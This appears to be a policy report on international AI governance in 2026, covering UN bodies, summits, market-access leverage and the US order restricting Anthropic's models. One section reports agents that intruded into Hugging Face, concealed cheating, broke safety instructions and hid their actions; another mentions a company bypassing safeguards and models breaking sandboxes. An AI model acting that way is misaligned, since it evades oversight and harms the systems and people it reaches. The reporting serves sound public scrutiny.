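The legal scholar Mujib Jimoh calls this kind of agreement "expressive hard law". As Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains, governments that sign get credit for supporting AI rules based on human rights, and the text is loose enough that signing does not force them to change their laws. A signature still has some legal effect, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties forbids signatories to defeat a treaty's purpose before they ratify it. Ratification can be slow for routine reasons, such as parliamentary timetables and legal reviews, so a single ratification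 in two years is weak evidence that the other signatories never meant to follow through.

### The Global Digital Compact

The UN's Global Digital Compact has less legal force than the convention. It is part of a General Assembly resolution, which generally does not bind even the states that vote for it. As Chesterman noted, the states made commitments themselves but only "call[ed] on" companies. A company that ignores the call breaks no law, and its home government has no legal duty to make it comply.

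The Compact led to two new institutions, a scientific panel on AI and a yearly conference called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325.

### What the scientific panel can find out

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN had selected them from more than 2,600 candidates through an open call and an independent review, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). They first met in March 2026, by video. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

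The Panel's job is to summarise existing research in annual reports and shorter thematic briefs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, compares it with the UN's climate panel. Governments help choose the climate panel's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, and each cycle takes six to seven years. Developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the AI Panel, but richer countries refused. Because governments don't approve its findings, the AI Panel can work faster and no government can dilute a finding about its own companies, but governments can also ignore the findings more easily.

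The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after about three months' work. The report covered seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), its central finding was that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Bengio added that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm.

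The first thematic brief, published on 21 September, was about a single case, the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Bengio said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI agent if it had a goal its developers did not intend, the skill to pursue it and surroundings that did not stop it. All three conditions had now occurred in a real system, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

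According to the brief, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Earlier press reports had put the number of agents at about 700. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that some agents concealed their attempts to cheat and some chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the group.

The obvious lesson the Panel drew from this was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", the UN's term for threats that states must face together. Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the Panel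 released this one as an unedited advance version, so the brief is best read as an early expert judgement on one incident.

#### No right to company data

The Panel cannot make a developer hand over anything. Its mandate is to work from existing research, and the General Assembly could not give it power to compel companies because the Assembly has no such power itself. The Panel has to rely on what developers publish or choose to share, and on what outsiders can observe.

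In the Hugging Face case, the EU's AI Office was not satisfied with the documents OpenAI had volunteered, so it sent a formal request backed by the threat of a fine, whereas the Panel could only have asked OpenAI again. After the brief came out, UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from "frontier AI labs" to engage with the Panel, and his own powers allow him to do little more.

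A panel that works from published studies can assess how AI affects schools or jobs, but it would struggle to judge whether an unreleased model is dangerous. The developer has most of the relevant evidence and may publish none of it.

#### Members who work for developers

According to Oweke, four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. One is Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind. Guterres has nonetheless described the members as independent of any government or company. They serve in a personal capacity, which means they don't speak for their employers, but their employers still pay them.

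On the day of the September brief, Barral was asked about a former Anthropic employee who said AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. She told journalists that scientists should work out what is known and unknown, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes both co-chairs, neither of whom works for a developer, making similar points at the same event, so her answer need not reflect corporate influence. The brief also does not look like the work of a captured panel, since it criticised a leading developer by name and described the traditional approach to safeguards as "unravelling".

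That developer was OpenAI, though, which competes with Google DeepMind. A member employed by one laboratory has a conflict of interest when the Panel reports on another's failure, because they may be tempted to be harsh on a rival or lenient towards practices that both companies share. Clear rules on when a member must step aside would help. But Oweke writes that the resolution that created the Panel did not even settle how the Panel would adopt its rules of procedure, because governments could not agree on detailed principles. The EU checks the recent contracts of outside evaluators, and a current employee of a developer would have great difficulty passing that check.

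The Panel still has a practical reason to include company employees. It has no right to company data, and employees know which published results are misleading and which tests laboratories have quietly abandoned. Confidentiality agreements limit what employees can share, but they can still tell other members that a question is badly posed. They hold only four of the 40 seats, though their influence would be more worrying if they wrote the chapters on frontier models.

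### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Nearly 170 states and more than 4,200 people took part, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis of the meeting. Speakers included the EU, Australia, Finland, Japan, Türkiye, Uruguay, and the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before.

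The General Assembly created the Dialogue for discussion and the exchange of good practice, and that is mostly what it produced. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports general calls for inclusive governance and a shift from ethics to implementation. The Geneva meeting placed no new obligations on companies. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

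The statements differed on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human-rights law, while the statements by Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. EJIL: Talk! describes universal access to AI technology, a recurring theme, as more promising. The written submissions support this view, since governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

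These priorities affect how hard governments are likely to press companies. A government that mainly wants chips, models and training for its citizens has less reason to antagonise the few companies that can supply them, and a company can offer cheap access in return for lighter rules. There is no evidence that anyone struck such a bargain in Geneva, but a coalition of 170 states that mostly wants access will be harder to turn into one that limits what developers may release.

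Guterres made the most specific requests to companies. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he asked them to accept an AI Child Safety Pledge. Under its first rule, no company should deploy a system that children can access unless it has child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. Companies would also have to stop their systems from generating sexual images of children and connect children in distress to human help. He also repeated an earlier request that companies publish the carbon, water and land footprint of their systems and run every data centre on renewable power by 2030.

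Taken literally, the first rule would restrict the release of almost all general chatbots, because children use them. The rule is a request from the Secretary-General, so it has no legal force. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, urged governments and companies not to wait for a structure that all 193 member states could accept.

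### The Call for Control, 21 September

On the day of the Panel's September brief, the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* during the General Assembly's annual gathering in New York. Its 22 signatories represented 20 states and the European Commission, for which Ursula von der Leyen signed. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Some reports mistakenly counted 22 countries. The states included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States and China, home to most leading developers, did not sign. By November the number of states had reached 32, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

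In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories call on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators. They also ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

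The word "mandatory" is odd in the Call, which doesn't bind its signatories or any company. A company can require tests of itself, but it can also drop the requirement, and the leaders did not promise to legislate.

The Commission is the signatory best placed to act on the Call. If the signatories want mandatory testing before deployment, the EU could amend the AI Act to clearly cover unreleased models and require approval before release. The Call did not commit von der Leyen to propose such an amendment.

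### The Security Council meeting, 23 September

Two days later the heads of three AI companies briefed the UN Security Council: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into. Bengio spoke as well. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of their proposals.

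| Speaker | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reporting; secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities |
| Amodei | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons; ways for states to verify commitments; common safety tests; notification of serious incidents |
| Delangue | Mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the records of what an AI agent did; wider use of open-source AI |
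| Bengio | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting system; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |

All four wanted better information about incidents, so this looks like the easiest point to agree on. Delangue's version would be the most demanding for developers, because full traces can reveal how a model works as well as what went wrong. His version would also suit Hugging Face, which suffered the intrusion and hosts open-source models.

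Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He also argued that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep those systems safe. But none of the proposals in the table would let an outside body reject that evidence and stop a release. A company could still decide how to respond to its score on a common test.

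Amodei said Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new release safe. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The two positions may be compatible, because the new promise lets Anthropic judge what is safe and how much delay is necessary. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, Bengio told the Council that the race was "not a law of nature" but a result of choices the companies had made.

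The Security Council has made states regulate private conduct before. In resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, it required all states to pass and enforce laws prohibiting private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require every state to prohibit AI developers from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Companies would still be regulated through national law, but the resolution would bind all states without ratification.

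The September meeting was a briefing, which creates no obligations. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that Council members disagreed about what should follow. The United States opposed a global regulator, while China called for stronger regulation, and both have vetoes. Amodei's narrow ban therefore has better prospects than a general regime for frontier models, but it would hardly affect developers' ordinary decisions about training and release.

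### The Bridgetown summit, 23 November

Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown two months later. Berliner Zeitung puts attendance at more than 250, citing UN information from before the event. At the end of the summit, Guterres called on states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that it would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. In his speech, Guterres asked states to develop the framework within a year.

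The framework is still a proposal, but if states adopted it and put it into law, companies would have to open their most advanced models to outside evaluators. The hosts' closing statement was a political appeal without firm funding, and the organisers had never planned a negotiated text. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg before the summit that the aim was "not uniform global regulation". Countries would keep their own rules but use comparable evaluations and common terms, and share lessons from serious incidents.

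Gill also wanted the framework to have "independent and credible oversight", which seems hard to achieve without regulation. An overseer can compare national rules and publish the differences, but only a government can force an unwilling developer to let evaluators in. The UN plans to continue the discussion at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. Guterres will have left office by then, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push.

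Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the bluntest demands on companies. She agreed with an interviewer that a laboratory should pay if its AI agent hacks a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to shut off a laboratory's models in an emergency, and added that the switch had to be "a condition of the sale".

Requiring a shutoff switch as a condition of sale is a promising idea for a small state because it takes a contract rather than a treaty. Barbados could write the condition into the agreement the next time a ministry buys an AI service. The switch could shut off a model that Barbadian customers use, but it would not stop the attack the interviewer described, because an agent attacking a bank could run on a server in another country, outside any contract with Barbados. The developer of an open-weight model would have no switch to offer.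 Other developers might decline the terms because a country of fewer than 300,000 people is a small customer. Barbados would have a better chance if many countries asked for the same clause.

Small states also need people who can recognise an emergency. According to figures that Gill cited from the *World Development Report 2026*, high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams, and low-income countries have six. More testers and engineers would help those countries even without a framework, which is part of the reason for Guterres's proposed Global Fund for AI.

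### Guterres's warning and the UN's guests

In Bridgetown, Guterres said power used to shift among countries but was now moving "from States, from governing institutions to a small number of companies and persons". He called it the biggest transfer of power in human history.

He is right that a few companies make most of the important decisions about frontier models, but the word "transfer" is doubtful because it implies that states had this power before. Barbados, for example, never had a say in what American technology companies built, and the EU has gained power over developers since August 2026. Guterres had been more accurate in Geneva, when he said that computing power, data and talent were concentrated in "a handful of companies and in a handful of countries". For most UN members, it makes little practical difference whether a decision is made by a company in San Francisco or the government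 in Washington.

Critics can reasonably ask why the UN, which is so worried about corporate power, keeps involving the companies in its work. Four members of its scientific panel work mainly for them. Three chief executives briefed the Security Council, and Microsoft's vice-chair, Brad Smith, addressed the Bridgetown summit by video. In July the UN launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose 40 or so members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the UN, similarly signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft on human rights and AI in 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

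The Commission is the hardest of these to defend. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that civil society groups and academics got no seats on it, and that they objected in an open letter that state and corporate perspectives alone cannot shape AI governance. The Commission has no regulatory role and is meant to expand access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides. But Nvidia and Microsoft have products to sell in those areas, and the people best placed to question whether a country needs those products are not on the Commission.

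There is still a good case for including companies. The UN cannot order a developer to reveal test results, so if it refused to meet developers, it would know less and they would keep the same power. Companies also disagree with one another. Delangue told the Security Council that the biggest risk was "asymmetry" between a few companies and everyone else, which is close to Guterres's own complaint. Legislators can also use companies' public statements later. If OpenAI opposes a law on independent testing, a legislator can quote what Altman told the Council about laboratories deciding alone.

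Company influence is easier to see in some roles than in others. An executive who briefs the Security Council is a witness whose employer is known to the audience. When a developer's employee helps write a scientific assessment, or an executive sits on a commission, readers can't easily tell which parts of the result that person influenced. The UN could reduce this problem at little expense by publishing members' financial interests, barring them from drafting passages about their employers or direct competitors, and giving civil society as many seats as companies on any body that includes companies.

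The evaluators in Guterres's proposed framework will need stricter rules than these, including one on how long ago an evaluator's ties to a developer must have ended for the evaluator to count as independent.

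## Market access and the power of home governments

A market access condition is a requirement that a company must meet before it may sell in a country or group of countries. Governments can impose one without a treaty or help from the developer's home government. How well it works depends on what the company would lose by not selling there. Barbados is too small to dictate terms to a developer on its own, but the government of a large market, or the governments of several small ones acting together, may be able to.

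### When a company gives in

A company that faces such a condition can follow the rule everywhere, follow it only where it has to, or leave the market. Let $M$ be its yearly profit in the regulated market and $W$ its profit in the rest of the world. Following the rule everywhere costs $C_{all}$. Following it only in the regulated market costs $C_{local}$, including the expense of maintaining a separate version. The three profits are

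$$M + W - C_{all} \qquad M + W - C_{local} \qquad W$$

The company stays if $M$ is larger than the lower of $C_{all}$ and $C_{local}$. If it stays, it applies the rule worldwide when $C_{all}$ is below $C_{local}$.

A hypothetical developer earns €1 billion a year in each of ten countries. Some of these countries start to require independent tests before release. The tests cost €0.5 billion in total, however many countries require them. The delay costs the company a tenth of a year's profit in each country where it accepts the delay. Making a separate version costs €0.6 billion.

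| Countries with the rule | Profit if it leaves them | Profit if it complies only there | Profit if it complies everywhere | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €9.0 billion | €8.8 billion | €8.5 billion | Leave |
| 2 | €8.0 billion | €8.7 billion | €8.5 billion | Comply only there |
| 5 | €5.0 billion | €8.4 billion | €8.5 billion | Comply everywhere |

If only one country requires the tests, the company withdraws the product there. If two require them, the company runs the tests for those two. If five do, it runs them for the whole world, because delaying the launch in the other five countries costs less (€0.5 billion) than keeping a separate version. This only works if the countries accept the same tests. If each needed its own tests and its own version, the company would face the choice in the first row of the table in each country, and would leave all five.

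The calculation leaves out some important factors. A rival may take the customers of a company that leaves, which makes leaving more expensive. A company may also leave a profitable market to discourage other countries from copying the rule. A country that badly needs the product will struggle to convince anyone that it would block it.

### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for how the EU sets rules for the rest of the world through its market. She expects it where five conditions hold: the market is large, the regulator is competent, the rules are strict, the people they protect can't easily move elsewhere, and the company finds it impractical to treat that market separately. Companies then choose to follow the EU rule worldwide, and foreign governments may later copy it. Microsoft, for instance, extended the main rights in the EU's 2018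 data protection law to its consumer customers everywhere.

AI fits the last condition poorly, at least for finished products, because a company can switch a chatbot off country by country. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until July, after the Irish data protection regulator raised questions. In 2024 Meta said it would keep a new Llama model that handles images out of the EU, and called European regulation unpredictable. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones until the spring of 2025 and blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. These cases are evidence that companies can easily treat Europe separately, but they reveal little about the AI Act's compliance costs because they all happened before its duties for model developers began.

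Rules about how a model is made are harder to confine to Europe. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world. If it respects European websites' opt-outs when it collects data, the version it sells in Brazil lacks those pages too. If it tests the model for the ability to make weapons, the result applies in every market. One would therefore expect the AI Act's rules on training and testing to spread beyond Europe, but not its rules on sales. This is hard to confirm from what companies do, because the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks before the EU required anything of them.

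The evidence that other governments copy the EU is even weaker. The London think tank Chatham House writes that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI" and that many likely imitators have given up on strict rules or turned to Washington or Beijing. It attributes this to governments' desire to attract investment and to the EU's shortage of chips and frontier developers, which makes European regulators easy to dismiss. That judgement is a little too sweeping, because South Korea has had a broad AI law since January 2026 that resembles the EU's in places, though one country is weak evidence of a wider pattern.

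### Making safety the price of entry

In a video message to the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, President Macron argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call, dpa-AFX reported. By then 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call.

The Call requires so little of its signatories that almost any company would sign to keep a large market. Google and Meta, which have not signed, would probably do so at once and change very little. France could hardly make signing a condition of market access on its own, because the AI Act sets common rules for the EU's single market. For the EU to impose the condition, the Commission would have to propose a new law, and Parliament and the member states would have to pass it.

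In an October 2026 commentary for Project Syndicate, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that middle powers make access to their combined markets depend on mandatory testing before release and independent audits. They have in mind India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. These countries would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and would agree, in time for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027, on limits that no developer may cross.

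The figures in the table's five-country row favour these countries, but the politics is harder. India, Japan and France did not sign the September Call for Control (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*), though Japan later signed the Paris Call. The September call was not binding, so a government that hesitated over it will hesitate more over closing its market. Each country also has a reason to let the others act, because one that stays out gets new models earlier and a developer can reward it with a data centre. Chatham House finds that middle powers' anxiety about access to frontier technology has already made them less willing to support strict rules.

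Some writers therefore advise middle powers to pursue more modest or different goals. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, tells AI safety advocates to stop pressing these countries to build global governance and to start from their national interests. Brookings, the Washington think tank, calls a joint effort crucial but says it "should remain modest" and should preserve choice, bargaining power and the ability to switch suppliers. The ability to switch also makes a country's threat to impose conditions on a developer more believable, because the country loses less if the developer withdraws.

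Some middle powers can bargain with chip supply as well as market access. Forethought, a research group, discusses a deal in which they would keep supplying the United States with advanced chips and get access to frontier models in return. Taiwan has TSMC's factories, and the Netherlands has ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Few other middle powers have anything comparable to offer.

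### What a home government can do in an evening

All these proposals assume that developers decide whether to sell, but in June 2026 the US government showed that it could take that decision away from them.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, a version of the same model with extra safeguards, was available for anyone to buy. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all its customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

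The government believed that a company had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that the company was Amazon. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took part in the exchanges with officials before the order, according to a person cited in The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. Amazon both hosts Anthropic's models and competes with them. Nothing suggests that Amazon wanted the models shut down, and it would have lost cloud revenue. But a host's leverage over a rival may also include direct access to officials.

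Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It had received only verbal evidence. It also said that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it uses a transparent process set by law.

The US government lifted its restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions have Mythos 5 again, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Four days later it lifted the whole order. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes these terms from a letter by the commerce secretary, Howard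 Lutnick. Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. No American statute requires such approval, and an executive order that Trump had recently signed had suggested that the government would not license models.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The Biden administration's controls on model parameters were similar, but nobody enforced them. Controls on chips are older and apply before a model is trained. Since October 2022 American law has required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, although successive administrations have changed which chips need one. Because the rules also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, Washington can influence who is able to train a frontier model. Neither the EU nor the UN has a comparable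 power.

The government does not always need an order to restrict a model's release. In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. Sam Altman wrote that he did not object to safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

A home government can also stop being a customer. In February 2026, during the dispute over military uses of Claude, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, report that one court permanently blocked a key designation but an appeals court upheld another, so the department may still remove Anthropic's products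 from its systems.

European enforcement looks slow by comparison. The Commission can also withdraw a model, but it has not opened a formal case in the four months it has had that power. The American order took effect the same evening, but it came without written evidence, a hearing or a published standard that other developers could have used to judge whether their own models were next. Europe is slower partly because it gives companies those protections.

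### Europe asks for access

Market access gives a regulator leverage over a company that wants to sell. For much of 2026, this leverage did not help the EU with Mythos, because the EU wanted the model and Anthropic would not supply it.

Anthropic previewed Mythos in April and gave it to 12 American technology companies and about 40 unnamed organisations. The British government's AI Security Institute also tested it. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network, according to Farrell (2026) in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*. Of the eight European cybersecurity agencies whose officials spoke to Politico that month, only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

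Being left out puts organisations at a practical disadvantage. Some of the organisations in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many the organisations fixed, so the figure may overstate the model's usefulness. Even so, a hospital or bank without such a tool is at risk if an attacker gets one first.

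In May Anthropic refused EU regulators access, while OpenAI said it would give them its latest model, Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reported. Late that month Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides then negotiated for months over the type and scope of access. One question was how much of European systems Anthropic could see while ENISA used the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. The American order complicated the talks further. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already released, Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported. By then ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

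| Model | Organisations in the United States | Britain's AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 12 named companies and others | Tested it | No access |
| Mythos 5, June | Vetted partners; only "trusted" ones from 26 to 30 June | Tested the safeguards of Fable 5 before launch | Access from September |
| Mythos 5.1, September | A set of approved organisations | No access before release | No access |
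| Mythos 5.2, November | Verified organisations; public-sector security teams on Amazon's government cloud from December | Tested the underlying model before release | Unclear |

Britain's AISI tests models only by permission, and its access proved less secure than it had seemed. Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI did not test before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reported that some British officials suspected Washington had asked for this, but nobody has confirmed it. Anthropic had said only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The September exclusion may have been a single episode, since AISI resumed testing with Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Help Net Security's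 *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Other countries gained access through lobbying or diplomacy. Three Japanese banks reportedly got Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. India's software industry association reportedly wrote to Anthropic to complain that Indian firms had been left out. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including India, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026).

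The Commission could plausibly have demanded access to Mythos for an evaluation. Since August it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models on the EU market, and Fable 5, which Anthropic sold worldwide, is built on the same model as Mythos. But an evaluation is meant to check whether the developer obeys the law. It would not entitle European agencies or hospitals to use Mythos on their own software, and it would not apply to a model that a developer kept out of Europe. Farrell suggests combining the EU's legal powers with Britain's testers. That would help the Commission make better use of the access it can compel, but would not reduce its dependence on others for access it cannot compel.

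The June order dominated discussion of AI at the G7 summit in Évian a few days later. Macron called it a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), though he thought it good that American officials recognised the danger. He also warned that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported that the leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to the most advanced American models. Such a scheme would help allies, but Washington would presumably still choose the partners.

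### Why Washington and Beijing resist outside control

The United States opposes a global regulator. According to Chatham House, this is because most of the leading companies are American, so Washington can regulate them at home and gains nothing by letting others share the decision. It also fears losing its lead to China. The June order fits this explanation well, since the administration prefers to shield its industry from regulation but was willing to control a model when it had sole authority to do so.

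The US government also puts pressure on other governments over their rules. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and laws, in his view, discriminated against American companies. That December the US trade representative named European firms, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, that might face restrictions in retaliation. Such threats change the regulator's calculation rather than the developer's, because the EU has to weigh the benefit of a rule against the damage to its exporters.

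The United States argues that these laws fall mostly on American firms. They do, partly because American firms dominate the markets concerned. The US threats were mainly about digital taxes and platform laws, and the Commission began enforcing the AI Act's duties for frontier models on schedule. But Chatham House lists fear of an American backlash among the reasons the EU turned from safety to competitiveness, along with industry pressure and the wish for growth. It is hard to say how much each contributed.

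China talks much more warmly about global governance. In July 2025 it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and a year later 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will be based. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. The news site Arab 48 adds Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members. Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the ceremony.

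WAICO is to be an intergovernmental body that promotes cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but these aims place no obligations on developers. Signing made the 29 countries founding members but did not settle when the organisation can act, because treaties of this kind normally need ratification first. Membership could still be worthwhile for a government that mainly wants models, chips and training. LaForge and Orr count on Brazil for their coalition, so its signature complicates their plan, although nothing prevents a country from joining both.

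China supported a global organisation and stronger regulation in general at the Security Council, but according to Chatham House it cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model parameters and training processes. Its worry is understandable, because an inspector who can examine a model closely enough to check it may also learn how to copy it. Without some such check, however, Chinese laboratories would remain closed to everyone except the Chinese state, and other countries would have to take developers' word for what they had built.

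### Two permissions instead of one

Home governments can reduce corporate control. Anthropic lost the use of its two best models for more than two weeks against its will, and it now works with officials on future releases. No supranational body has come close to doing that to a frontier developer.

There are also good reasons to expect governments and companies to end up on the same side. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) draws on a school of international political economy which holds that states often gain more by relying on powerful corporations than by constraining them. A state that can use a company's infrastructure to project power abroad has an interest in keeping the company strong. This is a position paper from before the Mythos dispute, and it does not test the theory.

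The June order gives the theory some support, though in an unexpected way. The government could cut off foreigners only because Anthropic had kept the models closed and could switch them off. A government that wants to decide who may use a model therefore has a reason to prefer closed models and a small number of developers that respond when it contacts them. Anthropic still vets its customers, sets its prices and decides what to train next.

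Foreign users are subject to control by both the company and its home government. A British tester or an Indian software firm that wants the most capable model needs Anthropic to agree and the US government not to object. The EU can add conditions to sales in Europe, but it cannot force Anthropic to sell a model or the US government to allow the sale.

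## Whether compliance costs favour large developers

Every condition the EU attaches to selling a model costs developers money. Critics of the AI Act often object that Google can easily afford these costs, but they could bankrupt a start-up, so a law aimed at the largest companies ends up protecting them from competition. The economic reasoning is sound, and an earlier EU law provides some evidence for it. But that evidence comes mainly from small firms with cheap products, and it is much less clear that the objection applies to the few companies that train frontier models.

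### The fixed-cost argument

Some compliance costs are roughly the same for every company. A developer has to write documentation and employ somebody who understands the Act, whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If $F$ is this yearly cost and $R$ is the company's yearly revenue, the burden is

$$b = \frac{F}{R}$$

which shrinks as the company grows. Suppose $F$ is €1 million.

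| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €10 million | €10 billion |
| Profit before compliance | €0.8 million | €2 billion |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 10% | 0.01% |
| Profit if everyone must comply | −€0.2 million | €1.999 billion |
| Profit if the rule exempts small developers | €0.8 million | €1.999 billion |

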